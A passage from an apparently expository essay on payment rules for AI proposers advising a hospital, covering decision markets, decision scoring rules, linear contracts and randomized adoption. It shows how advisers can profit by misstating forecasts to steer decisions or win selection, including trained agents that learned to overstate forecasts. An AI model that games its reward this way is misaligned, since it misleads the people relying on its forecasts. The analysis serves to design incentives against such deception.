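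A later, honest trader has no reason to correct this. If someone who knows that Y should be at 0.75 sells it down from 0.81 to below 0.8, the approver adopts X and the market cancels the sale, so they earn nothing. They can profit only by lowering the price slightly while keeping it above 0.8, which leaves the bad decision in place.

Understating the better plan is easier to undo than overstating the worse one. If the manipulator had raised Y to 0.75 and pushed X below that, a later trader could buy X back up to 0.8. The approver would then adopt X, and the purchase would count. The manipulator therefore loses nothing by understating the better plan, but this works only for whoever trades last. Overstating the worse plan leads to a small loss, but it also discourages other traders from correcting the forecast.

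Chen and colleagues give an example of the last trader's advantage. A company will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher chance of making a profit according to the market. It pays each trader the quadratic score of the new forecast minus that of the forecast it replaced. The market's current forecast is a 2/3 chance for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3.

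If the trader says so, the company invests in wind, and the trader earns nothing because the report did not improve the forecast for wind. If the trader reports 1/3 for solar but also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, and the trader expects to earn 2 × (2/3 − 1/3)² = 2/9. The company then has a one-in-three chance of profit instead of two in five.

The trader has bad news about the leading plan and can profit from it only if the company adopts that plan. An AI reviewer that found a serious flaw in the hospital's favorite plan would be in the same position. Good news about a runner-up causes the same problem. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a manager is about to hire developer B over developer A because the market puts B's chance of finishing on time at 80% and A's at 60%. A trader who believes A's chance is 70% can profit only by pushing the market's estimate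 for B below 70%, so that the manager hires A.

### Predictable plans and mispriced plans

Paying for improvements removes the pull towards predictable plans. If a trader believes *q* and moves the forecast from *p*₀ to *p*, the expected payment under the quadratic score is

2(*p*₀ − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The term *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which made plan B attractive to a lone forecaster, appears in both the new score and the old one, so it cancels. What remains is the size of the old error. The trader therefore steers towards whichever plan the market has priced most wrongly, whether or not it is predictable. In the hospital example, the two incentives can point in different directions:

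| Expected payment for an honest forecast of the adopted plan | Hospital adopts A (true chance 0.5) | Hospital adopts B (true chance 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lone forecaster, quadratic score | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Last trader, earlier prices 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B | 0.08 | 0 |
| Last trader, earlier prices 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B | 0 | 0.045 |

With the prices in the middle row, the trader wants the hospital to adopt the better plan and can be honest, but with those in the bottom row, the trader wants B and has to understate A's chances. Better information helps here, because the last trader has little to gain when market prices are already close to the truth. It doesn't help with a lone forecaster, whose preference for B depends only on the true chances.

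In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether people exploit this kind of market. Online participants saw how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black, then traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each. Each participant traded alone against an automated market maker. In one version, a computer drew from the urn with the higher final price and cancelled the bets on the other. Where manipulation was profitable, it earned on average about five times as much as honest trading.

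Some traders manipulated prices, but the effect was small. The worse urn ended with the higher price in 21.8% of cases, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both urns and nobody had a reason to lie. When Teschner and colleagues put two traders in each market, they found no significant manipulation and concluded that a second trader eliminates it.

That conclusion is too strong. The two-trader experiment had only 283 markets in which manipulation could pay, compared with 1,548 in the first experiment. Its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one that lone traders produced. The lone traders who manipulated also tended to push down the price of the better urn, which a second trader can profit from reversing. And the participants had eight rounds to discover the trick, while training can give an AI proposer many thousands.

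## Paying a share of the result or scoring the forecast

The hospital can avoid the bias towards predictable plans by paying its adviser a share of the result. Suppose the adviser is one AI proposer that knows about both plans and recommends one, and the hospital pays it 1% of the value the adopted plan produces. The adviser expects to receive 0.5 if the hospital adopts plan A and 0.25 if it adopts plan B, so it recommends A.

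Chen and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for the company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company would offer one expert a percentage of the profit and ask what to do. It could then follow the advice every time. The impossibility results for forecasts don't rule this out, because the expert never has to forecast the results of rejected plans.

However, the hospital learns only which plan is better, not how likely it is to succeed. The adviser would recommend A whether its chance of success were 0.5 or 0.26, and the hospital might not want to reorganize its wards for a 0.26 chance.

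### Adding a forecast to the share

A small repair to the Brier score produces both a recommendation and a forecast. Let *q* be the stated chance of success, and let *y* be 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier score is −(*y* − *q*)². Since *y*² = *y*, this expands to

2*qy* − *q*² − *y*.

The last term takes 1 from the adviser whenever the plan succeeds, which makes plan B attractive. The quadratic score has the same fault because, with two outcomes, it equals one plus twice the Brier score.

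Dropping the term leaves 2*qy* − *q*². If the true chance of success is *p*, the adviser's expected pay is

2*qp* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best report is *q* = *p*, and it earns *p*² on average. The adviser now earns more from the better plan:

| Expected pay for an honest adviser | Hospital adopts A (true chance 0.5) | Hospital adopts B (true chance 0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% outcome share | 0.5 | 0.25 |
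| Brier score | −0.25 | −0.1875 |
| 2*qy* − *q*² | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

This rule amounts to selling the adviser shares at a rising price. Each share pays 1 if the plan succeeds. An adviser that states *q* buys 2*q* shares at a price that rises steadily from zero to *q*, so it pays *q*² in total. If the adviser thinks a share in plan A is worth 0.5, it buys until the price reaches 0.5 and ends up with one share, for which it has paid 0.25. Owning the share gives it a reason to want the best plan, and the price at which it stops buying reveals its forecast.

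The algebra also works when *y* is a measured value, such as net patients treated, and *q* is the expected value. The hospital must then forbid negative values of *q*. Otherwise an adviser facing two harmful plans could earn more by recommending the worse one and forecasting the damage accurately, because an accurate forecast earns the square of *q*.

When every plan is unlikely to succeed, the rule gives the adviser only a weak incentive. If two plans have true chances of 0.02 and 0.01, the adviser's expected pay is 0.0004 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. The hospital can fix this by giving the adviser a free share before the sale begins, which raises its expected pay from *p*² to *p* + *p*².

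### What every proper rule has in common

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study the payment rules under which an adviser does best by recommending the best plan and forecasting its results honestly, when the approver will follow the recommendation. They prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, every such rule gives the adviser shares in the result or sells them at prices that rise with the number bought. The prices cannot depend on which plan the adviser recommends.

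They also prove that such a rule can give the adviser a strict reason to be honest about the expected value of the recommended plan, but not about anything else in the distribution of results. Suppose a third plan is certain to yield 49. Plan A yields either 100 or 0, so it is worth 50 on average, but its result is much harder to predict. If the hospital paid a bonus for describing the spread of results accurately, the adviser could earn a larger bonus on the certain plan and would recommend it instead. A smaller bonus would still cause this problem between plans whose values are closer together. The hospital therefore can't pay any such bonus, and the adviser loses nothing by describing plan A as certain to yield 50.

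This limit does no harm when the only possible results are success and failure, because the expected value then determines the chance of success. The limit matters more for a hospital that also cares about readmissions and wants to know the chance of a disaster.

An approver can partly get around the limit in two ways. It can use an ordinary scoring rule for facts that its decision doesn't affect, such as the severity of the coming flu season. It can also get a full forecast from somebody who has no influence on the choice. In one of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, an expert who knows the best action receives pay in proportion to the result, while a second expert receives a Brier score for predicting what that action will lead to. This works because the approver always follows the first expert. The approver would have to go ahead even if the second expert forecast a disaster, because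 heeding the warning would give that expert influence over the choice.

It also follows that no adviser may profit from failure. This rules out short selling, which traders in an ordinary decision market use to bet against a plan. An approver that wants to reward an AI reviewer for finding a fatal flaw can't let the reviewer bet on the plan failing. The approver can instead give the reviewer a share in whichever plan the hospital adopts, so that the reviewer gains when a better plan replaces the flawed one.

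### Stating the goal as a number

All of this requires the approver to put a number on the value of a result. That is easy when success is worth 100 and failure nothing, but much harder when a plan shortens the waiting list and also raises the death rate slightly. One could object that if the hospital could state its goal accurately, it could train an AI system to pursue that goal directly and would have little need for advice. Rewarding the AI only for the accuracy of its forecast avoids this problem.

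The hospital can wait and rate only the result that occurs, though, rather than value every possible result in advance. The adviser can forecast that rating. This brings back some reward for persuasion, but it should be harder to mislead someone about a result they can inspect than about a plan nobody has tried.

Chen and colleagues show that a payment rule of this general kind can serve an approver only if the approver never strictly prefers a lottery between two plans to the better of the two. Anyone who maximizes expected value meets this condition. A hospital that thought it fairest to draw lots between two groups of patients would not. The rule could not serve that hospital because an adviser never expects more pay from a lottery than from the plan that pays it best. The same result implies that the quadratic score is the right rule for an approver who wants predictable results for their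 own sake.

### Rivals paid on their own plans

In the open agency model, and in most real competitions, several proposers each submit a plan. The obvious payment is an outcome share for the winner. This is better than a flat fee, because a proposer that is equally likely to win with any of its plans will submit the most valuable one. But a proposer earns nothing if the approver rejects its plan, so its expected pay is the chance of adoption multiplied by the expected share. A plan with a 90% chance of adoption and a 30% chance of success is worth 0.27 to its proposer, while one with a 40% chance of adoption and a 60% chance of success is worth 0.24. The proposer therefore still has a reason to prefer the plan that is more likely to be adopted.

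The rule 2*qy* − *q*² does not cure this. It does deter the proposer of plan B from claiming 0.51 to beat plan A's honest 0.5, because that claim would lose it about 0.005 on average. But suppose that B's true chance were 0.3. Claiming 0.51 would then earn

0.3² − (0.51 − 0.3)² ≈ 0.046,

compared with nothing for an honest forecast that the hospital rejects. The hospital would get a plan that works 30% of the time instead of one that works half the time.

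In general, a proposer can expect to profit from any claim below twice its plan's true chance of success. Plan A's proposer could therefore exaggerate too. If it claimed slightly more than 0.6, its rival could not outbid it without expecting a loss. The hospital would then adopt the right plan, but only because Plan A's proposer had also learned to exaggerate, and the forecast would be inflated.

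The hospital can remove this temptation by charging the winner the runner-up's stated chance. The winner then receives *y* minus that charge, and the losers receive nothing. Plan A's proposer expects 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, while a rival whose true chance is 0.3 expects 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 if it outbids A. This is a second-price auction for one share in the adopted plan. A proposer that knows only about its own plan does best to state its true chance, whatever the others claim. However, the auction gives proposers no reason to tell the hospital what they know about each other's plans, and two that collude can keep the price low.

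An approver can sometimes work out what a rejected plan would have been worth. If two staffing plans differ only in how well they suit a busy or a quiet winter, the hospital can count the winter's admissions and calculate the value of each plan. Della Penna shows that paying advisers on this basis makes honest recommendations optimal whether or not the approver follows them. This works only if the approver's decision doesn't affect the uncertain fact, which is true of winter admissions but not of the success of a plan to clear the backlog.

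### A common share and the free-rider problem

The hospital could instead give every proposer a share of the result of whichever plan it adopts. If each gets 1%, both proposers expect 0.5 from plan A and 0.25 from plan B, so the proposer of plan B has a reason to point out that plan A is better rather than oversell its own.

A common share can give a proposer too little reason to work, because it collects the share either way. Suppose a proposer could spend 0.3 to develop a new plan with a 0.7 chance of success. If the hospital paid only the winner, the proposer would gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. With a common share, the new plan would raise its pay by only 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7, which is less than the 0.3 it would spend. The hospital would then miss an improvement worth 20. It could offer larger shares, but it would have to pay them to every proposer, and ten proposers with 1.5% each would take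 15% of the result.

Oesterheld and Conitzer find that part of this problem is unavoidable. A market pays experts for how much they improve the forecast, but a rule that must keep experts honest whatever they might know can't do that. Under such a rule, two discoveries that lead an expert to expect the same result must earn the same pay, even if only one of them changes the decision. Any such rule that makes honesty strictly better for the expert than lying also pays an expert whose information is worthless.

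They suggest setting the size of each expert's share beforehand, according to what the approver would pay for access to that expert's information. For an AI proposer, the hospital might estimate this from how much consulting the proposer improved earlier decisions. That gives developers a reason to build better-informed proposers, but a proposer still gains little from extra work on the current decision.

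### Proposers that cannot lose money

An adviser that states 0.5 under the rule 2*qy* − *q*² gains 0.75 if the plan succeeds and owes 0.25 if it fails. A small company or an AI agent with no assets may be unable to pay. If the hospital waives the debt, the adviser receives 2*q* − *q*² for success and nothing for failure. It then earns the most by claiming to be certain of success, so its forecast is useless, though it still recommends plan A.

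The hospital could avoid negative payments by adding a flat fee of 1. That is four times what an informed adviser expects to earn from the forecast of plan A, and an uninformed adviser would collect it too. With rival proposers, the hospital must also pay the fee to the losers, because a fee paid only to the winner would be another reward for being selected.

Outcome shares have a worse problem when a plan can do harm. Suppose a risky plan has an even chance of gaining the hospital 120 or losing it 200, for an average loss of 40. A proposer that received 1% of any gain and bore 1% of any loss would expect −0.4 and avoid the plan. If it bore none of the loss, it would expect 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it expects from plan A, so the harmful plan would earn it the most.

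The hospital can restore the right order by measuring results from the worst possible one instead of from zero. If it pays 1% of the amount by which the result exceeds −200, the proposer expects 2.5 from plan A and 1.6 from the gamble. But the hospital then pays 2 for a plan that achieves nothing, and the payment grows with the size of the worst possible harm. For plans that could do catastrophic damage, the payment soon becomes unaffordable. This problem arises only with money, since a training signal can be negative without anyone having to pay.

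Caution distorts recommendations in the opposite direction. Suppose an adviser values its pay at the square root of the amount, so it prefers steady income. A plan certain to produce 40 pays it 0.4, which it values at about 0.63. Plan A gives it a 50% chance of being paid 1, which it values at 0.5. The adviser recommends the certain plan, although the hospital gets 10 less on average. When the hospital sells shares, a cautious adviser also buys too few and so understates its forecast. Chen and colleagues assume that experts care only about expected pay, and consider this reasonable when the rewards are fairly small. Small shares in many unrelated decisions would also help, because gains and losses would partly cancel.

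### Plans the approver has not thought of

An AI proposer may find plans that the hospital has never considered, and a payment rule designed around familiar plans could work badly for them. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies an employer who knows only some of the actions open to a worker and judges each contract by its worst case. Suppose the worker keeps a third of the output and would earn 400 from a known action. The worker will choose a different action only if it also earns them at least 400. The employer receives twice as much as the worker, and so receives at least 800 either way.

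The same argument applies to a lone adviser with a 1% share. It can earn 0.5 by recommending plan A, so if recommending costs it nothing, any unfamiliar plan it prefers must leave the hospital at least 99 × 0.5 = 49.5. A bonus for reaching a target protects the hospital much less. If the hospital paid 1 whenever the result reached 10, the adviser would expect 0.5 from plan A but 1 from an unfamiliar plan that produced exactly 10. It would therefore prefer the unfamiliar plan, even though the expected result would fall from 50 to 10.

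Carroll proves that, among all possible contracts, a linear one gives the employer the best guarantee. A linear contract pays the worker a fixed fraction of the output, here an outcome share. The employer knows only that the worker will not choose an unfamiliar action that pays less than the known alternative. This sets a minimum for the worker's payoff, and a contract must link the two payoffs to turn it into a minimum for the employer's. Even a complicated contract gets its guarantee from some straight-line relationship between the payoffs, and a contract that follows that line exactly does at least as well.

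The size of the share depends on what proposing costs. If a known plan is worth *E* on average and costs the proposer *c* to produce, Carroll's formula puts the employer's guarantee from a share α at

(1 − α)(*E* − *c*/α),

as long as this is positive. It is largest when α = √(*c*/*E*). For a plan worth 50 that costs 2 to prepare, the best share is 20%, and it guarantees the hospital 32. If the hospital knew that no other plan existed, it could offer 4%, just enough to cover the cost, and keep 48. But a proposer with a 4% share would gain nothing from preparing that plan, so it might as well submit a worthless one that cost it nothing. When a plan costs only 0.02 to prepare, as it might for an AI system, the best share falls to 2% and the guarantee rises to about 48.

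Carroll's theorem assumes that both sides care only about expected money and that the worker's pay never falls below zero. An employer who knows exactly what the worker can do may prefer a nonlinear contract. In an example from *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026), the best linear contract leaves the employer with 3, while the best contract of any form leaves 3.5. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (2026) notes that the optimal contract is linear when only two outcomes are possible. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) considers an employer who is unsure of the worker's costs rather than of the possible actions. Linear contracts alone are not good enough in that case, but adding a share of the employer's payoff to another contract makes it much more robust.

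The guarantee's main weakness for AI proposers is that it covers only measured output. If deleting names from the waiting list counts as clearing the backlog, a plan to delete them satisfies the guarantee.

### Restricting which plans a proposer may submit

If the hospital can't pay based on results, it can still decide which plans it will accept. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, consider an agent who picks one of the available projects. The approver can check the chosen project but doesn't know what else the agent could have picked.

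Suppose a software vendor's AI system has found a plan that would earn the vendor 10 and the hospital 5, and may also have found one that would earn the vendor 4 and the hospital 40. If the hospital accepts any plan that benefits it, the vendor will always submit the first. If the hospital requires a benefit of at least 20, the vendor will submit the second plan if it has it and nothing otherwise. The stricter rule gives the hospital a chance at 40 instead of a certain 5, so it is better for the hospital if the probability that the system has found the second plan is more than one in eight.

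Armstrong and Vickers show that if the agent sometimes has a choice of projects, the approver should forbid some projects that would benefit the approver. If the approver cares only about its own interests, it should require a larger benefit from projects that the agent gains more from. Under fairly mild conditions, the approver should also permit a smaller fraction of projects when the agent has more to choose from. An AI system that can generate thousands of plans would therefore face a stricter standard than a consultant with two. The conclusion can change if the agent has to work to find projects, because the approver may then accept some mildly harmful ones to encourage the search.

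An approver can use a more flexible rule than a fixed standard. Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, look for the rule that minimizes the most an approver could lose by not knowing which projects exist. When the agent may propose only one project, the best rule always approves it if it is good enough for the approver, and otherwise approves it with a probability that falls as the agent's own gain rises. The approver does better by letting the agent submit two projects, the agent's favorite and the approver's favorite, but allowing more than two does not reduce the worst-case loss further. The approver must sometimes choose the agent's favorite, because otherwise the agent would leave the other one out.

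Competition among agents can also help. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (2023) models an approver who picks the best of several agents' proposals and pays none of them. In this model, the approver gets at least half of what it could get by searching all the agents' solutions itself.

These models assume that the approver can judge the proposed plan even though it can't see the alternatives. In Armstrong and Vickers's model, the result can be uncertain, as long as the approver knows as much about the proposed project as the agent does. A hospital can make rules about how much a plan would pay the vendor because it can check that amount, but it can't check a claim that the plan will work half the time in the same way.

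## Adopting some plans at random

An outcome share gives the hospital a recommendation, but no honest forecasts of the plans it rejects. To get those too, the hospital can choose by lottery. Chen and colleagues proposed giving every plan some chance of adoption and dividing each forecast's score by its plan's chance. They compare the approver to a teaching assistant who can grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect a question that the assistant rarely grades, unless it counts for proportionally more when graded.

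### The procedure

With one AI proposer forecasting both of the hospital's plans, the procedure has four steps:

1. The proposer states each plan's chance of success.
2. The hospital gives the plan with the higher forecast a 0.95 chance of adoption and the other plan a 0.05 chance.
3. The hospital draws a plan at random with those chances and carries it out.
4. Once it sees the result, the hospital works out the quadratic score of the forecast for that plan and divides it by the chance the plan had in the draw.

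The division barely changes the score if the draw picks the favored plan, but multiplies it by 20 if the draw picks the other plan. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

Let *d* be a plan's chance in the draw and *S* the score that the proposer expects if the hospital adopts that plan. The proposer's expected payment is then

*d*(A) × *S*(A)/*d*(A) + *d*(B) × *S*(B)/*d*(B)

= *S*(A) + *S*(B).

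The chances cancel, so the proposer gains nothing by changing which plan the hospital favors. The proposer can still affect the two scores, and it maximizes each one by forecasting honestly. The chances also cancel with any other number of plans.

An honest proposer expects 0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125 whichever plan the hospital favors. Understating plan A at 0.2, which greatly benefited the proposer before, now lowers the expected score on A to 0.32 and the total to 0.945. However, random adoption makes the hospital choose the worse plan one time in twenty, for an average loss of 0.05 × 25 = 1.25 per decision.

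A small lottery without the division would not make honesty the proposer's best strategy. With the same chances and unweighted scores, the proposer would expect a score of about 0.51 from honesty and 0.61 from understating A, because 95% of its score would still come from whichever plan it got the hospital to favor. For honesty to give the higher expected score without weighting, the hospital would have to adopt the worse plan at least 38% of the time.

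The procedure also fixes decision markets, where the company divides each trader's improvement by the adopted plan's chance in the lottery. With a weighted lottery, the trader with bad news about solar energy expects to gain 2/9 from an honest report, instead of nothing. By claiming that wind has no chance, the trader would now expect to lose 0.32, which is more than the bad news is worth. Traders don't need to know the lottery's chances as long as they trust that every plan has one, so the company can set them after the final forecasts.

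### Why every plan needs a chance

A decision rule has full support if it gives every plan a chance above zero of being adopted, whatever the forecasts. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can make honesty strictly best if and only if its decision rule has full support. The weighted score shows that full support is enough. Full support is also necessary because a forecast about a plan with no chance of adoption is never tested, which is why the hospital can't always adopt one plan outright.

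They also show that, for smooth scoring formulas, the payment has to vary inversely with the plan's chance of being adopted, so no smooth formula can avoid the large multipliers.

The rule that every plan needs some chance of adoption has a small exception when there is only one forecaster. If the hospital subtracts 0.5 from the quadratic score, a forecast of exactly 0.5 earns zero whether the plan succeeds or fails. The hospital could then leave a plan with that forecast out of the lottery, because the forecast would earn nothing even if it were scored. A forecaster who believed anything else would say so and be scored. But a plan with a forecast of 0.499 would still need a chance of adoption. Chen and colleagues prove that for any such exception, an arbitrarily close forecast puts every plan back in the lottery, and they doubt the exceptions are useful. Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General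 Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, derive the same conditions from a general theorem about rewarding honest reports. The theorem also covers cases where the designer can rule out some beliefs in advance.

### How payments spread out

The hospital can lose less from the lottery by lowering plan B's chance, but the rare payments then get larger. The figures below are for an honest proposer, whose average payment is 1.125 in every row. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how far payments typically are from that average.

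| Plan B's chance | Hospital's average loss | Payment if A is adopted | Payment if B is adopted and fails | Payment if B is adopted and succeeds | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 1.00 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.53 | 17.5 | −2.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 87.5 | −12.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.50 | 875 | −125 | 24.0 |

When the chance of adopting a plan at random is already small, cutting it tenfold also cuts the hospital's loss tenfold, but it makes the spread of payments about three times as wide and the largest possible payment ten times as large. If the chance can be arbitrarily close to zero, no budget is certain to cover the payments.

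Chen and colleagues instead start from the budget, the most the approver can pay. For each plan, the approver divides the largest unweighted payment the plan could require by the budget, which gives the minimum probability of adopting that plan. It then gives all the remaining probability to the plan it prefers. With a budget of 17.5, plan B needs a probability of at least 0.875/17.5 = 0.05.

The proposer can also end up in debt. An honest proposer that gives plan B a 25% chance of success owes 2.5 if the plan succeeds, and one that was certain and wrong would owe 20. Adding 1 to every score before dividing removes all debts, but it raises the average payment by 1 for each plan in the lottery, so ten plans would cost an extra 10 per decision. A cautious proposer would still value a rare payment of 17.5 at less than its expected value. The forecast for plan B would then count for too little,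 and the proposer could again gain by steering the hospital.

### Contracts in place of scores

Most prediction market users buy contracts rather than submit probabilities for scoring. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the weighted lottery to contracts. A contract pays one divided by the plan's chance of being adopted if the approver adopts the plan and the predicted result occurs. Otherwise it pays nothing, and traders get no refund if the approver adopts a different plan.

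Suppose plan B has a 0.05 chance of being adopted and a true chance of success of 0.25 if it is. A contract on its success pays 1/0.05 = 20 if plan B is adopted and succeeds. This happens with probability 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so the contract is worth 20 × 0.0125 = 0.25, the same as plan B's true chance of success. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that trading these contracts gives the same expected profit as the weighted scores.

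The two versions differ in who bears the risk. In Wang and Pfeiffer's numerical example, a trader raises one plan's forecast from 0.5 to 0.88 and lowers another's from 0.5 to 0.27. If the first plan has a 0.05 chance of adoption, the trader could lose up to 28.7 under weighted scoring, and the market's operator could lose 11.3. With contracts, the trader can lose only the purchase price of about 2.05, while the operator could lose about 38. The operator also can't cap its loss in advance, because traders can buy any number of contracts on a plan that later gets a small chance of adoption. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest outside insurers could take on this risk, collecting a fixed sum and paying out if the draw picks the unlikely plan.

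This version suits AI proposers with little money because they can't run up a debt, but it doesn't suit a hospital with a fixed budget.

### Training agents on weighted scores

The weighted score can also serve as a training signal. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested this on a bandit problem, a task in which a learner sees only the result of the option it picks. The approver chose between two urns and wanted one with mostly red balls. Each agent saw a single ball from one urn, revised the previous agent's forecasts and passed them on. The approver took the urn rated more likely to be mostly red 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time. Each agent's reward was its improvement in the logarithmic score divided by the probability with which the approver had chosen that urn.

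Groups of 3, 5, 9 and 15 agents all learned to forecast almost perfectly, as accurately as a single agent that saw every ball. Training time increased with the number of balls for the single agent but not for the groups. The approver did worse than an ideal decision-maker with the same information, which Wang and Pfeiffer attribute to the lottery.

Without the lottery, a lone agent still learned honest forecasts in most runs, but in others it learned to understate the urn it had no information about. In groups of three, the first agent learned to overstate both urns and took a much larger share of the reward. The later agents corrected its forecasts, so the final forecasts were accurate and the approver's choices were about as good as with the lottery. In this test, the lottery mainly made the rewards fairer.

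That result is weak evidence that designers can do without random adoption. The agents had only twelve adjustable numbers each and learned by small steps. A slight understatement reduces accuracy without changing the decision, so such agents often miss the larger lie that would benefit them. A language model that can reason about the approver's rule could find that lie directly.

Small chances of adoption also slow learning, because a model gets feedback on an unfavored plan only when the random draw picks it. With a chance of 0.001, that takes a thousand decisions on average. More generally, Hudson notes that arbitrarily small chances require arbitrarily large amounts of training data.

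### Keeping the promise

Once the hospital has the forecasts, it would do better to ignore the lottery and adopt plan A. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a manager must risk hiring the slower of two developers, and they concede that this is "simply not credible behavior".

If the hospital breaks its promise even some of the time, lying can again raise the proposer's expected reward. Suppose the hospital quietly switches to the favored plan half the times the draw picks the unfavored one, but still divides by 0.95 and 0.05. An honest proposer's expected reward is then about 0.83, while one that reports roughly 0.33 for both plans, with B slightly ahead, can expect about 0.85.

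Some funders already choose grant proposals partly at random. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that interest in this practice is growing and that surveys have found most PhD-level scientists support it. But a key reason for these lotteries is that reviewers can't tell which proposals are better, so a funder gives up very little by drawing lots among them. The hospital would have to carry out a plan it believes is half as good. Its promise to adopt some plans at random is more believable if software makes the draw and starts the plan before anyone can intervene.

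### Removing dangerous plans first

A hospital shouldn't give a plan that might kill patients a 5% chance of being adopted. It can remove such plans before the random draw, but then it can't score forecasts about them, so nothing rewards AI proposers for being honest about how dangerous the plans are.

If the hospital uses the proposer's own forecasts to decide which plans to remove, the proposer can again choose which plans count. Suppose the hospital removes any plan with a forecast below 0.2. If the proposer honestly reported a plan's true chance of 0.1, it would earn nothing for that plan. By claiming 0.2, it keeps the plan in the lottery and adds about 0.80 to its expected payment. Under the Brier score, the proposer would instead understate its forecast for plan B to get that plan removed.

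The hospital can avoid this by using a fixed rule or a separate reviewer to remove plans. The lottery then rewards honesty about every plan that remains. The reviewer's judgments stay untested, so the hospital must trust the reviewer on the plans where a mistake would be worst.

### Raising the stakes on a few decisions

Hudson points out that people may not know the exact probability they give each option, which the division requires. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, describes a simpler lottery that avoids this. The approver rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the approver cancels all bets and does what it likes, including following the forecasts. If it lands on 20, the bets count and the approver flips a coin to choose the plan. The forecasts can't influence the coin, so the approver doesn't have to weight one plan's score against another's.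 The random choice also helps with a separate problem, that market prices may reflect correlation rather than causation.

This lottery would cost the hospital 25/40 ≈ 0.63 per decision. Its main drawback is that it ignores the results of 19 decisions in 20, including those of plans the hospital would have adopted anyway, so the stakes have to be larger to make up for the canceled rounds. Raising them enough to keep the average payment at 1.125 would give a standard deviation of about 5.6, compared with 4.7 for the weighted lottery at the same cost.

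*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a LessWrong post about Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, takes the idea further by making only 0.1% of decisions at random and making the stakes on those a thousand times larger. An organizer who would normally spend $10,000 to attract traders would offer $10 million, and could insure against having to pay it for slightly more than $10,000. Or the organizer could run a thousand markets and let exactly one count, so that the same money backs all of them. The organizer could also make terrible options less likely to be picked at random, as long as market prices don't set the probabilities.

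Commenters objected that the money would sit idle while the markets ran, and that traders would want more than a thousandfold increase to research a question with a 0.1% chance of paying. Pooling addresses the first objection better than the second. A trader still has to study a thousand questions, on average, to be paid on one. That is a lot of work for people, but it may be practical for AI proposers that can forecast with little effort.

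A lottery still isn't sensible for a single grave decision. Dynomight hopes NATO would not decide at random whether to declare a no-fly zone. If the wrong choice would lose 10,000, keeping the average loss to 1 requires a chance of 0.0001 and a multiplier of 10,000. The forecast about the wrong choice would then almost certainly never affect anyone's pay. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) cites the bad choices, erratic payments and large worst-case losses as reasons to score forecasts against some other signal, so that the approver can take the best plan.

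### When lotteries are cheap

A lottery that sometimes adopts the worse plan loses, on average, that plan's chance of being picked multiplied by the gap in value between the plans. A lie that reverses the decision loses the whole gap. So if the gaps are similar across decisions, a 5% lottery is worthwhile, leaving aside what the hospital pays the proposer, when it prevents more than one wrong choice in every twenty decisions.

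Lotteries work best for small decisions that come up often, such as which reminder to send to patients before an appointment. If the hospital gives the wording it likes less a 5% chance each time, it will test that wording about 500 times in 10,000 reminders, and the worst result of any one test is a missed appointment. Repetition also makes the proposer's average payment less variable. If plan B has a 0.05 chance of being adopted, the standard deviation of the average payment falls from 3.2 for one decision to about 0.1 over a thousand independent ones.

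The hospital also loses less from the lottery if it can reverse the decision. If it can abandon plan B after a week, it loses only a week's worth of the difference between the plans. It should then ask for forecasts of the first week's results, since it will never see the later ones. The drawback is that the reward covers only effects that appear within a week.

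## Scoring rival proposers against each other

A lottery gets honest forecasts by sometimes making the hospital carry out the worse plan. Hudson avoids that cost by bringing in a second proposer. Two or more AI proposers each forecast the result of every plan. The hospital adopts the plan that looks best, scores everyone's forecast of that plan, and pays each proposer its own score minus the average score of its rivals. With *n* proposers, each one receives

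own score − (sum of rivals' scores)/(*n* − 1).

The payments always add up to zero, which is why the method is called zero-sum scoring.

Proposers may disagree, so the hospital also needs a rule for choosing. Under optimistic choice, it uses the most favorable forecast for each plan. If one proposer gives plan A a 0.2 chance of success and another gives it 0.5, the hospital uses 0.5.

Suppose there are two proposers and one reports honestly, with 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B. Under the quadratic score, the other can expect the following:

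| The other proposer's report | Plan the hospital adopts | Its expected score | Honest rival's expected score | Expected payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest about both | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 for A | A | 0.32 | 0.5 | −0.18 |
| 0.6 for B | B | 0.38 | 0.625 | −0.245 |
| 0.1 for B | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Understating A helped a lone proposer, but a proposer with an honest rival loses 0.18 by doing it. The rival's forecast keeps A ranked first, so the hospital adopts A and tests the false forecast. Claiming 0.6 for B gets B adopted, but the hospital then tests that claim too.

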